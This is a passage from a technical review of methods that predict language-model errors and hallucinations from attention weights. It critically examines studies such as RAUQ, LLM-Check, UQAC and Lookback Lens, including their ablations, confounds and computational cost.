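Removing the attention features raised AURC by 1.45. Removing the top five probabilities alone raised it by 0.40, and removing the variance alone raised it by 0.02, but removing both raised it by 6.23 (last row). The 0.40 increase therefore understates how much the model's own probabilities mattered compared with attention.

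The probabilities and their variance are largely redundant. If the top five probabilities are 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, their variance is about 0.12, whereas if they are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, it is 0.005. A predictor that has only the variance can therefore tell whether one probability is much larger than the others. A small loss after removing a feature means only that the remaining features can replace it, and two identical features would each appear worthless when removed alone.

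A large loss is more informative. The loss of 1.45 means that the lengths and probabilities in this predictor could not make up for the missing attention features. But it does not show what information those features carried, or whether a simpler input could have supplied it.

One possibility is that the attention features supplied some of the information that passage length would have given directly. Kamath and colleagues had included passage length, but Xie and Wang used question length instead. Attention weights depend on the length of the text, and the maximum in the formula also covers more tokens when the passage is longer.

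Kamath and colleagues improved on the answer probability by 2.07 points of AURC and 8.4 points of coverage at 90% accuracy without using attention. Xie and Wang, who used attention, improved on it by 2.02 and 8.7 points. The comparison is rough because the studies used different kinds of trees, somewhat different amounts of training data and different selections of questions, but it gives little reason to think that attention added much to what lengths and probabilities can provide. A direct test would have added passage length to Xie and Wang's predictor and then removed attention.

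### Recognizing the dataset

BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 39% on average in the other five collections. Because of this gap, a confidence score can rank answers fairly well just by separating SQuAD from the other collections. If half the questions came from SQuAD, a score of 1 for every SQuAD answer and 0 for every other answer would have an AUROC of about 0.72, even though it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones within either half.

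Xie and Wang tested SQuAD and the unfamiliar collections, the two halves of the data, separately, and the predictor lost most of its advantage over the answer probability. On SQuAD, AURC was 6.58 for the answer probability and 6.41 for the predictor. On the unfamiliar collections, it was 44.13 and 44.18, respectively. They concluded that the predictor mainly corrected the ranking of SQuAD answers relative to the others, and did little to improve the ranking within each group.

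Varying the training data supports the same conclusion. A predictor trained only on SQuAD questions had an AURC of 20.08 on the mixture, barely better than the answer probability, and one trained only on another collection had an AURC of 20.84. The gain appeared only when the training data contained both collections, which let the predictor learn how they differ.

Xie and Wang then used the dataset label directly, keeping the answer probability for SQuAD questions and setting the confidence to zero for all others. This crude rule had an AURC of 17.41, better than the full predictor with its attention features. Adding the label to the predictor lowered its AURC to 16.71. A deployed system would not have this label, so a feature that recognizes unfamiliar questions is still useful. But it would then be detecting unfamiliar text, whereas the original intuition was that it would detect when the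 model neglected a word in the question. Xie and Wang did not remove the attention features within a single dataset or with the label present, so their results don't show how much of the 1.45 points came from recognizing the dataset.

First-layer attention gave clearly the best results, and the other 11 layers performed about as well as one another. Xie and Wang suggested that information relevant to confidence may be lost after the first layer. Another possibility is that first-layer attention stays closest to the actual words and so reflects differences in vocabulary and phrasing between collections. The comparison fits either explanation. In both cases, the gain came from attention statistics in a single layer, without rollout or maximum flow.

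### Attention flow for students' questions

Neto (2023), in *Trusting Language Models in Education*, explicitly linked confidence to attention flow. To avoid misleading students with wrong answers, the method again used XGBoost on top of BERT, with attention-based features, to output corrected probabilities. The hypothesis, according to the abstract, is that uncertainty in the flow of attention is related to the quality of the model's response.

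The abstract does not define this uncertainty, give calibration figures, or compare the method with a predictor that does not use attention. Although it uses the word "flow", the features may not trace attention across layers as rollout does. The abstract is evidence that the idea existed by August 2023, but not that it worked.

### Predicting errors from the question alone

A predictor may not need information about how the model reached its answer. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, trained XGBoost on embeddings, which are vectors that summarize a text. They averaged the question-answering model's final-layer hidden states over the question and passage tokens to get a vector of 768 numbers. For comparison, they took one vector from a pretrained BERT that had not been trained to answer questions.

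The table gives the share of answers that each predictor correctly labelled as right or wrong. The second column covers questions from the two collections used in training, and the third covers questions from four other collections.

| Input to the predictor | SQuAD and HotpotQA | Four other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 58.2% | 56.8% |
| Kamath and colleagues' features | 62.6% | 61.2% |
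| Embedding from ordinary BERT | 63.5% | 62.3% |
| Embedding from the question-answering model | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| Kamath and colleagues' features plus the model's embedding | 67.4% | 65.4% |

The embedding from ordinary BERT contains nothing about the model's answer, probabilities or attention. It still gave better results than Kamath and colleagues' features, which came mostly from the model's output, even when these were supplemented with measures of how much the probabilities vary when random parts of the network are switched off. The predictor must have relied on properties of the text, such as the question's difficulty or the dataset it came from. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the model's embeddings, a straight line almost separated SQuAD from HotpotQA, but right and wrong answers were much harder to separate.

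Such cues can fail when the errors have a different cause. Zhang and colleagues also used an adversarial version of SQuAD, in which each passage ends with an added sentence that resembles the question and is meant to mislead the model. Their predictor labelled 61.1% of the answers correctly when trained on these passages, but only 53.2% when trained on ordinary collections. With Kamath and colleagues' features, the figure was 52.4% in both cases.

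Comparing attention features with the answer probability alone is therefore too easy a test. The features should also improve on a predictor that already uses the question and passage.

### Controlling for the text

Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, built a control of this kind, but with features from input attributions instead of attention. An attribution estimates how much a token contributed to the model's output. The two methods they used, LIME and SHAP, hide different combinations of tokens, run the model on each altered text and fit a linear formula to the resulting probabilities. A token's coefficient in that formula is its attribution.

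Ye and Durrett studied RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, trained on SQuAD. They summed the attributions for each category of word, such as proper nouns in the question or verbs in the passage. They expected the model to make more errors when it made little use of the question's proper nouns. They then trained a random forest on these sums, using 500 questions from the dataset they wanted to test on.

The control predictor used the same word categories and the features from Kamath and colleagues, but no attributions. Its inputs therefore described what kinds of words the text contained, but not how much the model had used them. The next table gives the area under a curve of answer quality against coverage, where higher is better.

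| Test collection | Answer probability | Kamath and colleagues' features | Control with word categories | Control plus LIME attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial SQuAD | 70.9 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.2 |

Predictors that used attributions outperformed the control on all three collections. The average gain over 20 random splits was 6.4 points on adversarial SQuAD (standard deviation 1.4), but only 1.1 on TriviaQA and 1.6 on HotpotQA. Each predictor was trained and tested on a single collection, so the gain could not come from recognizing the collection. These results are therefore better evidence than Xie and Wang's removal test that information about the model's processing can help predict errors, at least when a planted sentence causes many of them.

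Training on planted sentences did not help the predictor on ordinary questions. After training on adversarial SQuAD, the predictor with attributions scored 72.9 on TriviaQA, below the answer probability's 76.7. Transfer between the two ordinary datasets worked better. The predictor scored 77.0 when trained on TriviaQA and tested on HotpotQA, and 77.9 in the other direction, both slightly above the answer probability.

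LIME and SHAP attributions are also slow to compute because they require running the model many times for each question, while attention weights need only the run that produces the answer. Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023), in *CATfOOD*, extended the method to attention weights, both plain and multiplied by their gradients, and to importance scores based on gradients alone. SHAP took them three to four days to compute per experiment, while each of the other methods took one to two hours. They report that the faster methods can match SHAP and sometimes beat it.

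That result does not isolate the contribution of attention. In Sachdeva and colleagues' main experiments, the predictor also received a summary of the hidden states of the most important tokens. The attention weights served partly to select those tokens, and the hidden states may have carried much of the useful information. The experiments also mainly compared versions of the question-answering model, not predictors with and without attention.

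### Dependence on one model

A removal experiment measures what a feature adds for a particular model, and that contribution may change with retraining even when the architecture stays the same. Sachdeva and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on SQuAD with additional questions generated by larger language models. They then deleted most of the passage, keeping only the tokens with the highest attention scores, and measured how well the probability of the model's original answer held up. On a scale where 1 means no drop in probability, the original model scored 0.51 and the retrained models scored between 0.41 and 0.56, depending on the source of the extra questions. The relation between attention and the answer shifted with the training data, so a predictor fitted to one version may not suit another.

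Kostenok, Cherniavskii and Zaytsev (*Uncertainty Estimation of Transformers' Predictions via Topological Analysis of the Attention Matrices*, 2023) predicted the errors of BERT models that classify sentences, for instance as grammatical or ungrammatical. They treated each attention matrix as a network of tokens, removed the links below a rising threshold, and recorded when groups of connected tokens and closed loops appeared or disappeared. They report that a small neural network trained on these measurements predicted errors better than either the model's own probability or the same kind of network trained on BERT's hidden states.

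The last layer was the most informative in Kostenok and colleagues' experiments, whereas the first was the most informative in Xie and Wang's. The tasks and features differ too much to identify the cause. Recognizing unfamiliar text may have been the main source of improvement for Xie and Wang but no help to Kostenok and colleagues, who trained and tested on the same kind of sentences. The first layer's attention is therefore not always the most informative about BERT's errors.

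## Confidence scores that follow attention without training

A training-free score is a formula whose designers have to decide in advance which layers to use and whether a high attention weight is a good or a bad sign. But users can apply it to a single generated answer, on a new task, without collecting labels. Most of these scores are meant to detect hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the given text.

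### Attention from a token to itself

Several later papers use a simple attention statistic as their baseline. Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, proposed it under the name attention score. It uses the weight that each token gives to itself:

$$s = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log \alpha^{(h)}_{jj},$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens in the text and $H$ is the number of heads in the layer. In a generative model the mask puts zeros above the diagonal of the attention matrix, so the inner sum equals the logarithm of the matrix's determinant.

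Researchers disagree on whether a higher attention score indicates more or less hallucination. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) associates hallucinations with higher attention scores. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes strong self-attention as a sign of coherent reasoning and weak self-attention as a possible sign of hallucination. The second paper also uses a validation set to choose the layer and the decision threshold, so its version of the method still needs some labels.

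The measured performance is just as uneven. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) compares the attention score with token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The AUROC values below are averages over five datasets.

| Model | Attention score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.501 | 0.723 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.740 | 0.706 |
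| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.769 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.743 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.691 | 0.576 |

The attention score performs at chance on Llama-3.1-8B, the only model the paper describes as not "thinking" before it answers. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) also reports weak results for the score on this model, with an AUROC between about 0.49 and 0.67 on six sets of questions.

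Text length may explain part of the difference. If attention were spread evenly, token $j$'s weight on itself would be $1/j$, and the average logarithm of these weights would be −3.6 for a text of 100 tokens and −5.9 for one of 1,000. If a model writes more when it gets a problem wrong, the score will rank its answers partly by length.

### How RAUQ works

RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification) combines attention with token probabilities. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues based it on an observation about Llama-3.1 8B. When asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, the model answered with a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger. One attention head in layer 29 usually gave the previous token a high weight, but that weight dropped sharply at "falcon".

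They then compared right and wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. The head with the highest average weight on the previous token clearly separated right answers from wrong ones, while averaging over all the heads in the layer hid most of the difference. Attention to tokens more than two places back hardly differed between right and wrong answers.

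The method has four steps:

1. In each layer, average every head's weight on the previous token over the whole answer, and select the head with the highest average.
2. Set the first token's confidence to its probability, $c_1 = p_1$. For each later token, calculate $c_i = \alpha p_i + (1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_{i-1}$, where $a_i$ is the selected head's weight on the previous token and $\alpha$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
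3. Average $-\log c_i$ over the answer's tokens to get the layer's uncertainty.
4. Take the highest uncertainty among the layers in the middle third of the model.

For example, suppose $\alpha = 0.2$, an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the second token's weight on the first is 0.6. The first confidence is 0.9, and the second is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.59. If the third token's weight on the second is also 0.6, its confidence is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.59 = 0.46. If that weight falls to 0.1, the confidence falls to 0.23, although the token's probability is still 0.9, and the layer's uncertainty rises from 0.47 to 0.70.

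The score includes the carried-over term $c_{i-1}$ because a model can assign high probability to a token that follows from an earlier mistake. A low-confidence token lowers the confidence of the tokens after it, especially those that attend to it strongly.

The formula also lowers the confidence of longer answers, even though step 3 takes an average. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.9 has a confidence of 0.9. In a long answer whose tokens all have a probability of 0.9 and a weight of 0.6, $c_i$ settles at 0.18/(1 − 0.48), or about 0.35. Answer length could therefore account for some of RAUQ's ability to detect errors.

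### How much attention adds to RAUQ

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on seven question-answering datasets, three summarization datasets and two translation datasets, using nine models with 360 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured performance mainly with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), calculated over the first half of the rejection curve. On each of the four base models in the main comparison, RAUQ had the highest average PRR of the methods that need no labels.

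The table gives the mean PRR over all twelve datasets for Llama-3.1 8B, and these results show where the performance comes from. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability, so it uses no attention.

| Score | Mean PRR |
|---|---|
| LLM-Check's attention score | 0.069 |
| The same, on the answer's tokens only | 0.101 |
| The same, with RAUQ's selected heads | 0.144 |
| RAUQ with the attention weight removed | 0.330 |
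| Perplexity | 0.370 |
| RAUQ with attention but no carry-over, $\alpha p_i + (1-\alpha)a_i$ | 0.388 |
| Full RAUQ | 0.413 |

Together, leaving out the prompt's tokens and selecting heads double the PRR of the attention-only score to 0.144, which is still far below that of perplexity. The further increase to 0.413 is therefore mostly due to the token probabilities.

Removing attention from RAUQ lowers performance by 0.083, but this overstates attention's contribution. Without the attention weight, the formula becomes $c_i = \alpha p_i + (1-\alpha)c_{i-1}$, a running average in which the first few tokens have a large influence. This average does worse than perplexity, so part of the drop comes from the uneven averaging. Perplexity is the fairer comparison because RAUQ reduces to it when $\alpha = 1$. RAUQ outperforms perplexity by 0.043, which is the combined contribution of attention and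 the confidence carried over from the previous token.

About half of that gain comes from one dataset of science questions, SciQ, where perplexity scores 0.244 and RAUQ scores 0.506. Perplexity does unusually poorly there, while the probability of the whole answer, which penalizes long answers and uses no attention, scores 0.459. On the other eleven datasets, RAUQ beats perplexity by an average of 0.023.

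The advantage also varies by model. It is 0.037 for Gemma-2 9B, 0.025 for Falcon-3 10B and 0.004 for Qwen-2.5 7B. RAUQ's average AUROC on the four base models is 0.716, and perplexity's is 0.710. With Llama-3.1 70B on question answering, eight of the 14 other methods had a higher PRR than RAUQ.

Differences this small are hard to interpret because the paper's figures for RAUQ vary by almost as much. In two supplementary comparisons on the same model and datasets, RAUQ's mean is 0.388 and 0.395 instead of 0.413, mainly because its value on news summaries is 0.157 or 0.189 instead of 0.452. Those comparisons do not include perplexity, whose values may also have changed.

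For instruction-tuned models, Vazhentsev and colleagues replace the token probability with a signal based on token entropy and set $\alpha$ to 0.9. This gives the carried-over confidence a weight of 0.1, which attention reduces further. On Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, this version averaged 0.379, compared with 0.365 for the plain mean of the token entropies.

RAUQ is better at finding some errors than at confirming that an answer is right. Of the 20 TruthfulQA answers with the highest uncertainty, 19 were wrong, but so were ten of the 20 with the lowest uncertainty. Most of those ten were common misconceptions. A model that has learned a popular falsehood can repeat it with no sign of uncertainty in its probabilities or the attention between neighbouring tokens.

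### Replacing the attention weights

In another test, Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the attention weights with integrated gradients, which estimate how much each part of a network contributes to the output. They calculated these for the matrix that combines the heads' outputs, split the result into one piece per head, and used the values in the same formula. The mean PRR on seven datasets fell from 0.444 to 0.440. They conclude that RAUQ does not depend critically on attention weights and might work for models that have none.

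This result has two possible explanations. Integrated gradients and attention weights may both measure how much a token depends on the one before it, in which case the formula works because it accounts for that dependence, and measuring it with attention takes little compute. Or the formula may work with almost any multiplier below 1, because such a multiplier stops early tokens from dominating and lowers the confidence of longer answers.

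Testing a constant multiplier would help to separate these explanations. With $a_i$ fixed at 0.5, for instance, the formula keeps the fading and the length effect but uses no information about attention. The only constant among the published variants is 1, which is equivalent to removing attention. The version without carry-over is some evidence for the first explanation, since it uses the attention weight as a separate term and beats perplexity by 0.018.

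The method was inspired by the observation that attention drops at an error, which suggests comparing each weight with the head's usual level. Vazhentsev and colleagues tried subtracting the average of the preceding weights, or of the last five, from each weight. The mean PRR fell to between 0.36 and 0.37. Much of that fall again comes from the unstable news-summary dataset, but the averages on the remaining datasets were lower too. The weight itself therefore worked at least as well as its drop from the usual level.

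### RAUQ with attention rollout

RAUQ follows attention along a chain of tokens but treats each layer separately. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (*The Map of Misbelief*, 2025) tested whether attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices across layers, gives a better value for $a_i$. They also tried the plain average of all heads in a layer. For each, they used either the weight on the previous token or the mean weight over all earlier tokens, and for some versions the mean over the prompt.

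Their eight datasets cover two types of hallucination. An extrinsic hallucination is an answer that the model's training data does not support, such as a description of an animal that does not exist. An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the text in the prompt or goes beyond it. If a passage says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, the answer is an intrinsic hallucination even though it is true.

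The table's middle column is the AUROC on all datasets combined, averaged over six instruction-tuned models. The last column is for Qwen-2.5-7B on passages that contradict themselves, where the right response is to say that the question has no answer. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.

| Score | All datasets, six models | Contradictory passages, Qwen-2.5-7B |
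|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.752 | 0.504 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.769 | 0.469 |
| RAUQ (selected head, previous token) | 0.789 | 0.709 |
| Average of heads, previous token | 0.793 | 0.696 |
| Rollout, previous token | 0.793 | 0.685 |
| Average of heads, all earlier tokens | 0.793 | 0.703 |
| Rollout, all earlier tokens | 0.793 | 0.682 |

Rollout does no better than averaging the heads of one layer. With the previous token, the two versions differ by less than 0.002 on every model. On the contradictory passages, both rollout versions do worse than the single selected head.

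Semantic entropy was the best method for detecting extrinsic hallucinations, because a model without the relevant knowledge tends to invent something different each time. It did poorly on intrinsic hallucinations, where the model often repeats the same wrong answer. The versions that average attention over the prompt or over all earlier tokens scored best on these. Hajji and colleagues say this is because these versions measure how much the model relies on the given text.

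The formula does not support that explanation. Each row of an attention matrix sums to 1, so a token's average weight over $n$ earlier tokens cannot exceed $1/n$. With a prompt of 200 tokens, $a_i$ is at most 0.005, and the carried-over term almost vanishes. What remains is $c_i \approx \alpha p_i$ for every token except the first, which in RAUQ keeps its full probability. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the uncertainty is then roughly

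$$u \approx -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p_i + \frac{T-1}{T}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The first term is the logarithm of perplexity, and the second depends only on the length of the answer. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the second term adds 0.80 for a two-token answer and 1.53 for a 20-token answer. The first term is only 0.11 if every token has a probability of 0.9.

With the selected head, averaging over the prompt and averaging over all earlier tokens both gave an AUROC of 0.722 on the contradictory passages, compared with 0.504 for perplexity. Hajji and colleagues attribute the near-identical results of the two versions to the averaged weights being small. If the weights are that small, most of the improvement over perplexity must come from the length of the answers. This may also explain why four versions all reach 0.793, since the average head also gives the previous token little weight.

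Two features of the experiment also make the combined figures look better. Hajji and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by searching for the best AUROC on labelled benchmarks that also appear in the test, so these versions are training-free only in a loose sense. They also pooled all the datasets before calculating AUROC, which means a score can achieve a high AUROC by distinguishing between datasets, as in Xie and Wang's experiment with SQuAD. For Mistral-7B, the version with averaged heads assigned high uncertainty to questions about things that do not exist, low uncertainty to answerable questions about a passage, and intermediate values to unanswerable ones. But Hajji and colleagues note that within the passage-based dataset alone, the score separated answerable from unanswerable questions much less clearly.

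### Following attention back from the answer

When a model solves a mathematical problem, most of its output is intermediate steps, and the probability of the final answer given those steps is usually close to 1. A better measure of confidence would be the probability of the answer given only the question, summed over every possible sequence of steps, but there are far too many sequences to enumerate. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, reduce the sum to a few tokens, which their method, UQAC, finds by following attention backwards from the tokens of the final answer.

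For each of these tokens, UQAC sets the weight on the first token of the prompt to zero, because many models attend to it regardless of content. It also scales down the weights on the ten most recent tokens, which tend to be high whatever the tokens are. It then selects the 16 heads with the lowest attention entropy in the whole model and takes the highest weight that any of them gives to each earlier token. It adds these weights up over the answer tokens and keeps at most the top three tokens in the working. It repeats the search from those tokens until it finds no new ones.

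This produces a chain of tokens running backwards through the model's reasoning. UQAC keeps the ten tokens in the chain whose output vectors are most similar to those of the answer. It then replaces these tokens one at a time with alternatives, ignoring alternatives with a probability of 0.01 or less. This leaves an average of about seven versions of the chain, and the confidence score is the sum of their joint probabilities with the answer.

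To see how this reduces overconfidence, suppose the chain has a single token, the intermediate result "24", with a probability of 0.6. Given "24", the model produces its final answer with a probability of 0.99. The only likely alternative to "24" is "26", which has a probability of 0.3 and would lower the probability of the same final answer to 0.1. UQAC's confidence is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.62, well below the 0.99 that the model assigns to the final answer after "24".

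Li and colleagues tested the method on nine instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, MATH contains harder competition problems, and BBH mixes reasoning tasks. Each cell gives AUROC followed by expected calibration error (ECE), both in percent.

| Score | GSM8K | MATH | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the final answer | 60.7 / 48.4 | 73.9 / 43.7 | 66.1 / 38.1 |
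| Probability of the whole response | 66.7 / 50.0 | 79.0 / 50.0 | 63.6 / 45.3 |
| UQAC | 61.3 / 33.6 | 69.5 / 25.8 | 66.7 / 24.2 |

UQAC has much lower calibration error than the probability of either the final answer or the whole response. It ranks correct answers above wrong ones about as well as the final answer's probability does on GSM8K and BBH, but clearly worse on MATH. The whole response's probability ranks answers best on GSM8K and MATH. Li and colleagues attribute this to length, since wrong answers came with longer working and longer texts have lower probabilities.

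The calibration result is less impressive than it looks, because Li and colleagues discarded answers until half of those remaining were right. On such a sample, scoring every answer 0.5 would give no calibration error. The probability of the final answer has a large error because it is nearly always close to 1, and the probability of the whole response has a large error because it is close to 0. A method that produces values in between will have a lower error even if it barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Calibration could be quite different for a model that is right 90% of the time.

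To test whether the backward chain matters, Li and colleagues skipped it and selected the ten tokens from the whole response by their similarity to the answer. On three small models, average AUROC fell by 1.0 point on GSM8K, 1.8 on MATH and 1.4 on BBH. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, skipping the chain improved AUROC on GSM8K and MATH. The chain may help to find relevant tokens, but the tokens selected by similarity alone are nearly as useful.

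### Tracing retrieved text through every layer

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. The model can still answer wrongly if it doesn't use the relevant sentence or if it uses an irrelevant one. In *Information Flow Reveals When to Trust Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier confidence scores are computed from only a few layers and so don't capture how information moves through the whole model. They trace this flow layer by layer to estimate how much each token of the retrieved text contributes to the output.

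The method uses the trace to adjust the model's confidence with two measures, called simulatability and concentration. Simulatability is higher when the tokens that contribute most to the answer are also the most relevant to the question. Concentration is higher when the answer draws on only a few tokens. For a question about the year a bridge opened, both measures would be high if the answer drew mainly on the sentence with the opening date, and low if the contributions were spread over details of the bridge's length, cost and architect.

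Neither measure can catch every error. A model's attention may concentrate on a single wrong sentence. A correct answer may also have low concentration if the question needs information from several places, such as one that compares two bridges. Measuring relevance separately should help with the first problem, since a wrong sentence is often less relevant, though it does not help if the retrieved text is on topic but false.

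Xu and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.70 for their method, compared with 0.65 for the next best. Among these scores, this result is the best evidence that tracing information through all the layers helps. But their method also compares the trace with the question's relevant content, which RAUQ and the attention score do not do, so the higher AUROC does not show how much of the improvement comes from the additional layers.

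Changing only the number of layers made little difference in the studies that tested it. Hajji and colleagues gained nothing by replacing the heads' average with rollout. RAUQ's mean PRR on six datasets was 0.380 when it took the highest uncertainty over the middle third of the layers, 0.377 over all layers, and 0.385 with layer 22 alone. Simple attention statistics can also do well without following attention across layers. HeadEntropy, which measures the spread of attention in individual heads, averaged 0.741 in the comparison where LLM-Check's attention score averaged 0.688. The main evidence for following attention across layers is therefore Xu and colleagues' result, which concerns answers based on retrieved text.

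### Cost and access

The clearest advantage of these scores is speed. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 8B, running on an Nvidia H100 processor, took an average of 1.16 seconds per answer without a confidence score and 1.17 seconds with RAUQ, an increase of 0.3%. Sampling methods took 6.1 to 10.7 seconds, an overhead of roughly 400% to 800%, because they generate several more answers. Sriramanan and colleagues report that their scores, which include one based on hidden states, ran up to 45 and 450 times faster than other methods. Perplexity, however, is just as fast as RAUQ.

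UQAC takes more computation because it runs alternative versions of its chain through the model. The model can process these versions in parallel because they don't depend on one another, whereas it has to generate a newly sampled answer token by token.

Some training-free methods use attention only to choose the inputs for further runs of the model. In *Attention-guided Self-reflection for Zero-shot Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) split a question into the two thirds of its tokens that receive the most attention and the remaining third. They have the model answer each part separately. If the model's answer to the full question was right, the first part should usually lead to the same answer and the second part should not. The score is the difference between the two answers' overlap with the original answer. With two Llama 2 models, the score's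 AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.99 on three datasets, higher than for methods that sampled five more answers. The method needs three runs of the model instead of one.

In *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) switch off different sets of attention heads and measure how much the resulting predictions disagree. They report that when the answer is based on a given text, this disagreement helps predict errors beyond what the model's output confidence alone can predict. This method too requires extra computation for every altered version of the model.

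All of these scores require access to the model's internals, which companies generally do not provide when they offer a model only through an online interface. One workaround is to feed the finished answer to an open model and use that model's attention instead. According to *ICR Probe* (2025), LLM-Check does this when the original model is closed, and Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest it for RAUQ. The open model may detect that a question is ambiguous, but its attention weights describe how it processes the answer, not how the closed model produced it.

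Even with an open model, the attention weights may not be available in normal use. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention process the attention matrix in small blocks and never store the whole matrix. Llama-3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so storing the full matrices for a text of 8,000 tokens would take about 130 gigabytes (65 billion numbers at two bytes each). An operator would have to use a slower implementation or calculate the required weights separately, and the measured overhead of 0.3% may not account for this.

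The scores differ greatly in how many attention weights they need. For each generated token, RAUQ needs only one weight per head in the middle layers, or 416 for Llama-3.1 8B. A modified fast implementation could return these with little overhead. Rollout needs every row of every layer's attention matrix, including the rows for the prompt, so it quickly becomes impractical as texts get longer.

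## Predictors trained on the attention maps of generative models

A correctness predictor learns from labelled answers which attention heads to use and whether high attention suggests a correct answer, whereas a training-free score has to fix both in advance. Researchers have a model answer hundreds or thousands of questions, label each answer as right or wrong, compute one or more numbers from every attention head, and train a small classifier to predict the labels from those numbers. The classifier is usually logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. Heads that behave differently in right and wrong answers get large positive or negative weights, and uninformative heads get weights near zero.

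In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues tested LLM-Check's attention score, which adds up one value from each attention head. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score had an average AUROC of 0.54 across six collections of questions. When they gave those values to logistic regression as separate inputs, the average rose to 0.80. Adding up the heads had cancelled most of the useful information in the attention matrices.

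However, the predictor depends on its training data and on one model. A weight learned for head 5 in layer 12 does not apply to a model with a different arrangement of heads. *LEMON* (2026) aims to remove this restriction by learning from attention maps in a way that transfers to new models. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) extended the approach to models that process speech, and also found that its effectiveness varied by model and that it needed training for each task.

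### Supported answers and correct answers

Studies in this area use "hallucination" for two different things, so their predictors learn different targets. Some studies label an answer by whether a supplied passage supports it, and others by whether it is correct, usually by comparing it with a reference answer.

In Hajji and colleagues' example, a passage wrongly dates Google's founding to 2001. A predictor of whether the passage supports an answer should accept 2001 and reject 1998, while a predictor of whether the answer is correct should do the opposite.

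Attention should help predict whether a passage supports an answer, because a model has to draw on the passage to follow it. The argument is weaker for trivia questions without a passage, where the facts have to come from the model's learned weights. A high AUROC for one target is therefore no evidence of a high AUROC for the other.

### Lookback Lens

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, predicted support. They suspected that a model is more likely to depart from a passage when it attends mainly to the text it has just written. For each head and each generated token, they computed the lookback ratio

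$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{\bar a_{\text{context}}}{\bar a_{\text{context}} + \bar a_{\text{new}}},$$

where $\bar a_{\text{context}}$ is the average attention weight on a token of the given context and $\bar a_{\text{new}}$ is the average weight on a token the model has already generated.

The ratio uses average weights per token, so it differs from the share of attention that goes to the context. If a head gives 0.6 of its weight to a context of 100 tokens and 0.4 to ten new tokens, the averages are 0.006 and 0.04, and the ratio is 0.13. After 100 new tokens, the same split gives a ratio of 0.6. The ratio tends to rise along an answer even if the head's split stays the same. Weight on the first token of the prompt also counts as attention to the context, although many heads attend to that token regardless of the text.

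Chuang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is now old. Each of its 1,024 heads gives one ratio per token. They averaged each head's ratios over a stretch of text and passed the averages to logistic regression. The data were 1,000 summaries of CNN/DM news articles and 2,655 answers to Natural Questions, with documents supplied for each question. GPT-4o marked the passages in each response that the source text did not support, and its judgments agreed with a human check in 97% of 70 summaries.

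The predictor was tested on stretches of text that were entirely supported or entirely unsupported, and on windows of eight tokens, which can contain both supported and unsupported text. The table gives the AUROC when training and test data came from the same task. The comparison predictor used the hidden states of layer 28, one of the strongest layers.

| Input | Answers, marked stretches | Summaries, marked stretches | Answers, 8-token windows | Summaries, 8-token windows |
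|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.912 | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.853 |
| Hidden states | 0.914 | 0.833 | 0.973 | 0.952 |

Predictors trained on attention matched or beat those trained on hidden states on the marked stretches, but did clearly worse on the windows, which are closer to real use. Chuang and colleagues emphasize instead that predictors trained on lookback ratios transfer better to new tasks.

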